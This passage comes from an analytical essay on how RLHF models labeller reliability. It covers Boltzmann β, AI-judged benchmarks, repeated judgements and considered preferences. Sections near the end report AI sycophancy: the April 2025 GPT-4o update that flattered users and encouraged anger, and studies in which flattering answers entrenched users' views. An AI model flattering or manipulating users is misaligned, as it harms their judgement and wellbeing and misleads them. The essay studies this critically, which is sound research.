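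The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the training settings list a single random seed. A test of different values of λ gives some idea of the noise. The weights are nearly the same at λ = 2.5 (0.50 to 0.69) and λ = 3 (0.50 to 0.66), yet the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores are 36.40 and 39.08. That difference is almost as large as the main result, a rise of 2.75 points. There is probably a gain, since all six values of λ beat standard training on both benchmarks in the table, but it averages 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard.

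Dropping contested pairs is reasonable if labellers disagree because of random errors. But in the researchers' examples, labellers tended to agree on questions with a verifiable answer and to disagree on creative writing and personal advice. All four labellers preferred the same explanation of the Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, but they disagreed about the best advice on keeping food warm. Careful labellers can disagree because one wants a short list of tips and another wants a full explanation. If the method removes such pairs, the model learns less about questions where people want different things.

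### What an AI judge can measure

The benchmarks would not reveal this loss, because the judge has to choose between two answers even when people would reasonably disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) finds that AI judges fail to account for such disagreement, and that features people disagree about, such as response style, strongly affect evaluations. A higher score may therefore mean that a model's answers are closer to what the judge prefers.

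A more serious problem is that the AI judge may share the labellers' mistakes, because developers usually train it partly on human comparisons too. If labellers tend to overrate pleasant falsehoods, the judge may have learned to do the same, and the benchmark would then reward the error that the training introduced. The length correction in AlpacaEval shows that researchers can remove a bias of this kind once they know about it, but it doesn't correct biases that nobody has looked for.

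*All that Glitters* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of classroom teaching quality. By the usual measures, some of the AI models seemed better than human raters. After allowing for unreliable labels, the paper found that these models relied on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases.

AI-judged benchmarks are still useful for finding large failures, such as SimPO's collapse on HelpSteer2. But a gain of two or three points on them is weak evidence that a model serves people better, and even weaker evidence that it fits their considered values.

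### Lowering β for choices that look biased

The experiments in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* use questions with a correct answer instead of AI-judged benchmarks. In the Linda problem, a famous example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

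The main dataset has about 29,000 questions that cover 29 cognitive biases. For every question, the researchers created one label that favours the correct answer and three that favour the biased one. No real labellers took part. An AI judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, then estimated the probability D that each choice reflected a bias, and the researchers set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30(0.4 − D)))

β falls sharply as D rises, from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5. The researchers trained a reward model with these values and used it to train Mistral-7B, which then answered 2,900 new questions ten times each.

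| Version of Mistral-7B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every label | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β set by the AI judge | 67.6% |

The second row shows how training can amplify errors in the labels. Three quarters of the labels were wrong, but almost all of the trained model's answers were wrong, because the reward model scored the biased answer higher and the language model learned to give the higher-scoring answer. Lowering β for all labels from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 made no real difference.

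We can work out why. Consider a single question, and let β₁ be the value for the label that favours the correct answer and β₂ the value for the three labels that favour the biased one. Starting from equal scores, the first label pulls the correct answer up with a force proportional to β₁, and the other three pull it down with a force proportional to 3β₂. The correct answer ends up with the higher score only if

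β₁ > 3β₂

No single β can satisfy this, because then β₁ = β₂. For the same reason, lowering β on every question that tends to cause bias doesn't help if it affects all four labels equally. An experiment on a smaller dataset of 205 questions confirmed this. Only 9.4% of answers were correct when β depended only on the question, compared with 54.6% when it depended on the labeller's choice.

So the information about which answer is right came from the AI judge. The labels for each question favoured the wrong answer by three to one. Joint estimation of utilities and reliabilities would have done badly here, because it treats people who disagree with a consistent majority as unreliable. The judge had presumably learned about cognitive biases from the text it was trained on. The researchers also gave it 20 questions with known answers for each bias, and reversed its scores for any bias it tended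 to get backwards.

The method's success therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model answered correctly over 80 percentage points more often than one trained with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

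A useful comparison would be a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. If it did equally well, the labels would add nothing on these questions. Real labels might still contain information the judge lacks, but this dataset can't show that, because its labels came from a fixed procedure.

The questions are also an unusually favourable case. Probability theory gives the Linda problem the same correct answer for everyone. But if a labeller preferred a reassuring answer about a medical symptom to a blunt one, the judge would have to assess how much reassurance a reasonable person should want. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism and limit their claim to biases that psychologists have long studied.

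*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) also varies β to reflect how well a labeller's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, this method relies on the task's difficulty, which it estimates from signals such as the time a labeller spends or from a model's predictions. In a setting where labellers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

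This approach can't reverse a mistaken majority on a single question, but a reward model applies what it learns from some questions to others. Suppose labellers compare short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones. On easy questions they can check the facts, and they pick the accurate answer 73% of the time. On hard questions they judge by length and pick it 27% of the time. If there are equally many of each and all labels are treated as equally reliable, the estimated utility gap between the two kinds of answer is zero. If the developer sets β, the assumed reliability, to 1 on easy questions and 0.2 on hard ones, the estimated gap is 0.74 in favour of the accurate answer, compared with 1 on the easy questions alone.

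The correction uses labellers' own judgements on questions they can handle, so the developer doesn't need an answer key. But the developer must still know which questions are hard, and people must care equally about accuracy on easy and hard questions. The method would also miss mistakes that labellers share on questions that look easy.

### Predicting reliability from who the labeller is

When a labeller has judged only a few pairs, a developer might predict their reliability from what is known about them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this with 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. It models a labeller's reliability, β, as a weighted sum of traits such as age, education, location and experience with language models. It estimates these weights and the reward model's weights together, adjusting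 each set slightly in turn, and fixes the scale by setting one trait's weight in advance.

β was 0.283 higher for labellers aged 55 to 64 than for the comparison group, and 0.203 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English added only 0.009. The researchers interpret such differences as differences in rationality. But PRISM deliberately includes people from 75 countries with varied views, and its questions often have no correct answer. A group whose tastes are closer to the shared reward function will also get a higher β, even if its members are no more careful.

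The reported confidence intervals, such as 0.183 to 0.192 for ages 35 to 44, are too narrow. The calculation treats all the comparisons as independent, but each of the about 1,500 labellers made 28 on average. The precision of an age group's estimate depends more on how many people of that age took part than on how many comparisons they made.

The same framework gives a confidence interval for the utility of each answer. In one example, a user asked for a Bloody Mary recipe. The first answer gave a recipe for a Bloody Maria, which has tequila instead of vodka. The second described the right drink but then added unrelated personal messages. The first answer's estimated utility was higher by about 1.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.7 for the difference. The interval reflects uncertainty about the utilities that best fit the labels, so a developer can't tell from it that the recipe is for the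 wrong drink.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether caution improves the choice of answers. A language model wrote up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The researchers compared picking the answer with the highest estimated utility with picking the answer whose interval had the highest lower bound. They scored the picks with a different reward model, which they treated as the standard, and the cautious method scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both methods used the same estimated reliabilities, so the result supports caution about uncertain scores but doesn't show that modelling labellers' reliability helps.

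The ordinary method did worse when it had more answers to choose from, which bears on whether more accurate utilities lead to better models. Its picks had an average score of 295 when it chose among 40 answers and 244 when it chose among 128. A larger selection should contain better answers, but it also contains more answers that the first reward model overrates.

### Adjusting for how people use a rating scale

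PRISM's comparisons come from ratings between 0 and 100. One person may rate most answers around 80 and another around 50, even if they agree on which ones are better. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this after training the reward model. Each labeller gets a straight line that converts the model's score into that person's expected rating:

rating = slope × model score + offset

Because many labellers gave few ratings, Raj pulls each labeller's slope and offset towards the average for all labellers. If τ² is the true variance between labellers and V is the sampling variance of one labeller's estimate, that estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), and the average gets the rest. When the two variances are equal, the result is halfway between the estimate and the average.

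Among 1,394 PRISM labellers, using one line for everyone gave a typical prediction error of 25.52 points. Using a separate line for each labeller reduced the error to 23.73, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% lower than with a single line. The adjustment made predictions worse for 28.1% of labellers. It pulls the lines of people with few ratings most strongly, so Raj recommends checking whether this affects minority groups more.

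Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. When one labeller compares two answers, the offset cancels out because it shifts both ratings equally. The slope is the closer equivalent of β, so the small gain from adjusting slopes is discouraging for anyone hoping to gain much from estimating β. On MultiPref, the method reduced the error by only 0.47%.

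The adjustment also leaves the order of answers unchanged, because it is linear with a positive slope. The share of pairs ordered correctly was 68.34% both before and after. The adjustment can matter only where the size of the gap between scores affects the result, as in reinforcement learning.

Raj also looked for links between these lines and six traits, including age, education and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and the offset was statistically significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This makes it doubtful that a developer can predict reliability from such traits, as Liu, Lu and Sun try to do. However, they combined more traits and modelled choices instead of ratings.

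In a further experiment, Raj relabelled the pairs using the adjusted scores and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B in a single run. These large gains may have little to do with differences between labellers, because when both answers in a pair have the same labeller, the adjusted scores rank them just as the original reward model does. The improvement could come mainly from replacing noisy individual choices with the reward model's predictions.

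### Ordinary users as labellers

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they meant by their question, but they have little reason to choose carefully, and a company can't slip in test questions with known answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads carefully should pick the stronger model more often than one who clicks at random. They assume that

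P(picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, someone with η = 1 picks it 74% of the time and someone with η = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. After 50 comparisons, these two are usually distinguishable.

The choices alone don't determine η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly inattentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for every user, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few dozen comparisons.

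Researchers tested the idea on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When a user was attentive, a reward model made the choice; otherwise, the choice was random. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained Qwen2.5-7B on their choices.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Wins against the untrained model, all users | Wins after filtering | Wins with true attentiveness known |
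|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In tests where the two answers came from different models, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points. It had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users picked each answer equally often. The last column shows that knowing which users were attentive would have helped just as much in that case, but there was no way to tell from their choices.

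As in many simulations, the labellers are designed to fit the model, and when they pay attention they all judge answers by the reward model's scores. A real user might read both answers carefully and prefer the weaker model's because it is shorter or simpler. If a user did this often, the method would classify them as careless and remove their choices, and the trained model would move further towards the kind of answer its developers already considered better.

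## What studies of labellers show about their errors

The Boltzmann model predicts that people who judge the same pair twice will sometimes contradict themselves, mostly when the two options are close in utility. If labellers also have the same utilities, it predicts that when a group splits evenly on a pair, most members are close to guessing. Studies that ask people to repeat their judgements broadly support the first prediction, but the best evidence on evenly split groups goes against the second.

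### When people judge the same pair twice

Developers rarely pay the same labeller to judge a pair twice, so few datasets contain repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the test closest to RLHF. The researchers took questions people had asked ChatGPT and had a language model write two answers to each, one using stored information about the person and one without it. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better".

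Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would show this 68% agreement if the two judgements were independent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That is a plausible amount of Boltzmann noise. But the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance, because only 29 pairs were in the "slightly better" group. People could also call a tie the second time, which counted as a change, so they may have reversed their choice in fewer than 32% of cases.

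Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more repeats, but on a different kind of question. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, elderly dependants and time on the waiting list. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers chose three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

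We can use the published averages and standard deviations to estimate how often two judgements of the same pair differ, whether two people made them or one person made both.

| Pair of patients | Split of all choices | Two people differ | One person differs from themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, 1 | 63:37 | 47% | 20% |
| Controversial, 2 | 53:47 | 50% | 19% |
| Controversial, 3 | 72:28 | 40% | 17% |
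| The three easy pairs | about 99:1 | under 2% | under 2% |

Choices on the pair that split 53:47 don't fit a single shared utility function. If everyone shared one and nobody had a negative β, each person would pick the better patient at least half of the time, so an overall share of 53% would mean that most people were close to guessing. Someone who guesses ten to twenty times picks their more frequent answer about 60% of the time by luck, but these people picked theirs 86% of the time. Negative βs can't explain this either, because a person who reliably picked the worse patient here would also do so on the easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed.

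So most of the disagreement on the controversial pairs came from stable differences between people. We can't assume the same proportions apply to RLHF, because these were moral dilemmas and the researchers wanted pairs that would divide people. But *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a small study of AI answers, suggests the same pattern. People rated how similar two answers were in meaning on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating again in 19 of 24 repeats, but agreement between people was low, at 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

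Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers used only the pairs that did not repeat to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate the person's utility gap on the repeated pairs. People were more consistent when the gap was larger, by about 4 percentage points for each extra unit of gap, measured in log-odds. This is a fairly good test of the Boltzmann model, because the gaps came from different choices than the ones they helped to predict.

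Other results fit the model less well. People who weighed more features contradicted themselves more often, even on pairs with the same estimated gap. The weights also drifted, so sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less. Many people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show whether these people were getting tired or working out what they thought. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on the same topic, describes two people who, when the interviewer asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count.

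Repeats could also give developers a way to measure reliability that doesn't punish unusual values. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose giving each labeller some pairs twice and checking whether the answers match. Their model is

P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs that the labeller judges carefully and δ measures how unstable even careful judgements are. Someone who prefers gentle answers when everyone else prefers blunt ones can still get a perfect score.

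The problem is that they assume δ is small without measuring it. The 68% agreement in the ChatGPT study implies that η(1 − δ) = 0.36. That fits people with perfectly stable views who judged only 36% of the pairs carefully and, equally well, people who judged every pair carefully but had a δ of 0.64. A developer who wrongly assumed that δ is near zero would conclude that careful people were guessing. The test also can't detect a labeller who always picks the longer answer, since that person never contradicts themselves.

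### What lies behind the disagreement

Some judgements may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in PRISM where the same person had rated answers to nearly identical prompts. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

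The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer clearly different ratings. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to opinions that people seemed to form on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These counts don't measure how common each cause is, since the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. PRISM's labellers also rated several answers side by side, so a greeting may have scored 10 because an answer next to it was better.

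The Boltzmann model handles a labeller who has no preference between two greetings well enough, because the utility gap is zero and the labeller's random choices average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of people's paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The less consistent labellers also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

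Any method that gives consistent labellers more weight would also make the resulting model stricter. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be an artefact of the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered ratings, so we don't know whether it would have been better. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it hard to screen people in advance.

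Letting people check their own work can separate mistakes from other disagreements. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Initial agreement between labellers was 0.35, on a scale similar to the one above. It rose to 0.50 after they withdrew the labels they no longer stood by, and to 0.69 after colleagues reviewed the labels too. The rise to 0.50 is good evidence that some disagreement comes from slips that people can recognise themselves. The further rise is harder to interpret, since removing labels that other people reject increases agreement whether or not those labels were wrong.

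The remaining disagreement can have several innocent explanations. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous items, uncertain labellers, genuine disagreement and questions with more than one right answer. For chatbots, *Diverging Preferences* sorts the causes into unclear requests, different tastes in style, refusals and labelling errors. Most of the disagreements it examined did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a finding that preferences diverge for systematic reasons on over 30% of examples.

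Many disagreements are also mild. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house labellers with members of the public on 209 pairs, and both groups could call a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. If ties weren't allowed, many of these cases would look like contradictions.

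Where labellers live and who they are may matter too. Kirk and colleagues recruited labellers from many countries for PRISM and concluded from their case studies that it matters who provides the feedback. But Raj's analysis showed that it is hard to tie such differences to particular traits, so a developer can't infer whose preferences a given labeller represents just from knowing that people differ.

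Labellers can also understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. All three could be careful and perfectly consistent, and agree about what makes a good chatbot. Repeating pairs or estimating βs would not reveal the problem, but clearer instructions might fix it.

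### Choices that depend on more than a utility gap

Psychologists have known for decades that offering people a third option can change their odds of choosing A over B. The Boltzmann model rules this out, because it makes those odds depend only on A and B. Suppose A is an 80% chance of winning £10 and B is a 40% chance of winning £20, so both are worth £8 on average. Now add D, a 35% chance of winning £18. D is worse than B in both respects, but it offers a bigger prize than A. Adding an option like D makes people more likely to choose B over A.

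*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) builds on a theory that explains this as a sensible response to limited information. People can't work out exactly what each option is worth, so they rely on a rough impression of its overall value and rough comparisons of individual features, such as which prize is bigger. They choose whichever option looks best given all of these. B beats D on both features, which counts in B's favour, while A beats D on only one.

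The researchers fitted this model to four datasets of real choices about hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. One version predicted choices significantly better than Bradley–Terry and two other models on three of the datasets, but an existing model of context effects did better on the car dataset.

The voting districts are the most relevant case because people compared them in pairs, as in RLHF, choosing which of the two looked more compact. The simpler version of the new model predicted these choices only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, reducing the usual measure of prediction error by less than 2%. But the two models inferred very different utilities. The researchers compared these utilities with separate rankings, in which small groups of people had ordered whole sets of districts. Bradley–Terry's utilities ordered about 58% of pairs the same way as these rankings,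 barely better than chance, while the new model's did so for about 81%.

The researchers used only six sets of districts, and they relied on their knowledge of the model to keep its parameters within plausible limits. The result is still a reason for caution, because developers often judge a reward model by how many new choices it predicts correctly, and two models can do this almost equally well but give very different estimates of what people value.

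People also simplify. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, reanalysed the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. They assume that people first edit each feature and then combine the results, for example in this form:

P(patient 1 over patient 2) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(patient 1) − hᵢ(patient 2)])

Here σ is the logistic function from the Boltzmann model, and hᵢ is the person's own way of scoring feature i. One participant cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependent children but hardly at all about whether there were one or two. Expected years of life mattered to this person only when the patient had no dependants.

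The new method predicted that person's choices correctly 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard model that adds up weighted features. Across everyone, both methods were correct about 90% of the time. Rules like this one are little problem for RLHF, because the choice still depends on a difference in utility, and a neural network can learn utilities that jump at a threshold.

Some people in the interview study tallied how many features favoured each patient and ignored the size of each advantage. A labeller could judge chatbot answers the same way, by counting which answer wins on more of accuracy, clarity and warmth.

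| | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and warmth, and C beats A on clarity and warmth. The labeller always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can produce these choices. The Boltzmann model fits them best by giving all three answers the same utility, which predicts a 50% chance of each choice, so on these answers it cannot distinguish this consistent labeller from someone who is guessing.

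### Beliefs and working conditions

A labeller's choice can also depend on what they expect the trained system to do with it. For example, a labeller might compare two videos of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along a cliff and one where it takes a longer, safer route. The cliff road is better if the car always drives perfectly. A labeller who thinks the car will sometimes swerve should prefer the longer route, even though nothing went wrong in either video.

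Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's judgements. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared a faster drive with a more cautious one in 15 pairs of videos. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

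Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers analysed only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. So the experiment shows that beliefs can shift preferences, but it is little evidence of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

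It is less clear whether labellers' accurate beliefs lead to better training. In a simulation, the researchers varied how often an agent made random moves and how often the labeller thought it did. When half of the agent's moves were random, it did best if the labeller knew this, but when only a tenth were random, it did better if the labeller wrongly assumed that none were.

Two labellers can want the same thing and judge with equal care, yet choose differently because they expect different behaviour from the model. An algorithm that estimates β would treat this as a difference in reliability. If most labellers shared a wrong belief, such as that users always check what a chatbot tells them, the error would be systematic.

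Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a labeller's state of mind could have a similar effect. Labellers who read distressing material for long periods might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the judgements come from labellers in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by d, that answer's overall share of choices rises by f × d.

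Even a small shift could matter after training. If f is 0.2 and d is 0.15, a balanced pair moves from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. When the penalty τ for moving away from the starting model is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. With τ at 1, the odds would rise by only 13%.

These values are illustrations, and the proposal hasn't measured anything yet. Evidence of strain among workers comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people review violent or abusive material, rather than from comparing chatbot answers. The planned pilot would examine the style of three versions of one language model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures of comfort and validation work, but not whether anyone's state of mind caused a difference. Showing that would require either a controlled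 experiment or records of how individual labellers' choices changed with what they had been reading, which only companies have.

### Mistakes that many people share

The errors that matter most for RLHF are those that many labellers make in the same direction, since more data doesn't remove them. Confident wording seems to cause one such error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that were more or less assertive, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors in them. The workers were less likely to notice factual mistakes in the more assertive answers. This is a clearer case of error than most, because a labeller who later learned that the answer was false would presumably want to take back the judgement.

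Flattery has a similar effect on ratings, but it is less obvious that liking it is a mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Sharma and colleagues found in existing comparisons that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use the model again.

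A labeller in that experiment would have read the answer and accurately reported liking it, and would probably have given the same rating the next day. The reason to doubt the rating is that the answer also affected something else they may care about, such as their relationship with the other person. A record of their choices doesn't show this effect.

People don't always prefer answers that try to please them, though. When researchers in the study of repeated ChatGPT judgements told the model to use personal information wherever it could, people preferred the answer that used none by 49% to 35%, and the rest called it a tie. So a developer can't assume that labellers will overrate anything that caters to them, and has to test each suspected bias separately.

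Developers also can't rely on labellers' explanations of their choices. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. An explanation is weak evidence that a choice was sound if the person can explain the opposite choice equally well. The original choices may still have been good, since a person can choose for good reasons and forget them a minute later.

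Wu also reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing a random 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. At higher rates, the effect depended heavily on which labels were reversed. The learned rewards remained largely intact when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs on which a reward model's scores differed most, but were nearly destroyed when Wu reversed the 30% on which the scores differed least.

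Wu reversed every close pair in the experiment, whereas random error can at worst turn a close pair into a coin flip. The result is therefore less of a problem than it first seems for the Boltzmann model, which says that people err most on close pairs. The experiment better shows what happens when something like confident wording leads most labellers to the wrong choice on pairs that are hard to judge.

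### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a preference of this kind can get into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI suspected that a new reward based on user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update also included fresher data and better use of memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

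Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in the small test with users, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good test results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

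OpenAI withdrew the update because the model encouraged anger as well as paying compliments, and the company was concerned about users' mental health and emotional dependence on the model. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This bears on step 5 of the argument, that a model trained on more accurate utilities fits people's considered values. The users in the small test were the people the model was meant to serve, and their ratings probably reflected what they liked at that moment. The model did well on those ratings, yet within days its developer decided not to keep it. More precise estimates of what users liked in the moment would not have closed the gap between the model and their considered values, and might have widened it.

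We can't tell from this case whether estimating labellers' reliability would have helped, because OpenAI has not reported doing so. If flattery appealed to most users, joint estimation would have given less weight to the few who disliked it, much as OpenAI gave less weight to its expert testers when it decided to launch. If flattery appealed mainly to people who rated answers in a hurry, the same method might have reduced the problem. We know what OpenAI concluded about the update, but not what the users who gave it a thumbs-up would have said after using it for a month.

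## Whether a recovered utility is what people value on reflection

Users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o may have accurately reported what they liked. To call their preference a mistake, we need a standard other than their choices. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, but they disagree about whether people have settled preferences that such a standard could recover.

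### Two standards of error

In a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are what the person would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted only true preferences to count in moral decisions. But he also held that the final test of what is good for someone must be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. On this principle, we can tell people that they want the wrong thing only if it conflicts with something they want at a deeper level.

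Harsanyi excluded even true preferences if they came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A labeller might enjoy an answer because it humiliates someone, and might still enjoy it when calm and fully informed. A developer with a perfect record of people's true preferences would therefore still have to decide which ones a model should satisfy.

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts from judgements people have actually made. He sets aside those they made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from the answer, and calls the rest considered judgements. He then adjusts these judgements and general principles until they fit each other. Rawls was writing about justice, not about what is good for an individual, but his filter is easier to apply to labelling than Harsanyi's ideal, because a developer can ask whether a labeller was hesitant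 but can't observe what they would choose if they knew everything relevant.

The Boltzmann model fits its utilities to the choices without using either standard, so for a single labeller an error is a choice that differs from the one they usually make.

Suppose a labeller judges 100 pairs of answers about how to stop a nosebleed. In each pair, one answer correctly recommends leaning forward, and the other recommends tilting the head back, which sends blood down the throat. The labeller learned as a child to tilt her head back, and she picks that advice 95 times. Her log-odds of picking it are 2.9, so the model assigns her a strong and reliable preference for it and counts her five correct choices as errors. By Harsanyi's standard, the other 95 choices are the errors, because she wants to stop the bleeding safely and would reverse them after reading a first-aid leaflet.

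We can write this as

log-odds = β(g + s)

where g is the utility gap she would endorse if she knew the facts and s is the shift that her false belief causes. Careless clicking lowers β, while a false belief changes s. If β is 1 and she would favour leaning forward by 2 with the facts, s is −4.9. Her choices reveal only the total, so even a perfect estimate of β would not separate g from s, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

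The two standards can also disagree about a labeller who seems erratic. Someone might prefer short answers on working days and long ones at weekends, with good reasons for both. If 70% of their judgements fall on working days, the model infers a mild preference for short answers and treats the other 30% as errors, though the labeller would endorse those judgements too on reflection.

### Whether there is a preference underneath

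The nosebleed example is easy because there is a fact about which advice works. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept corrections of this kind. For instance, people who overpay for electricity because the tariffs are confusing have fairly clearly made a mistake. They object to economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes even when there is no objective ranking of the options, and then try to reconstruct what the person "really" prefers.

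In one of their examples, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received a mug and then said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with exactly the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. This difference is hard to defend as rational, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

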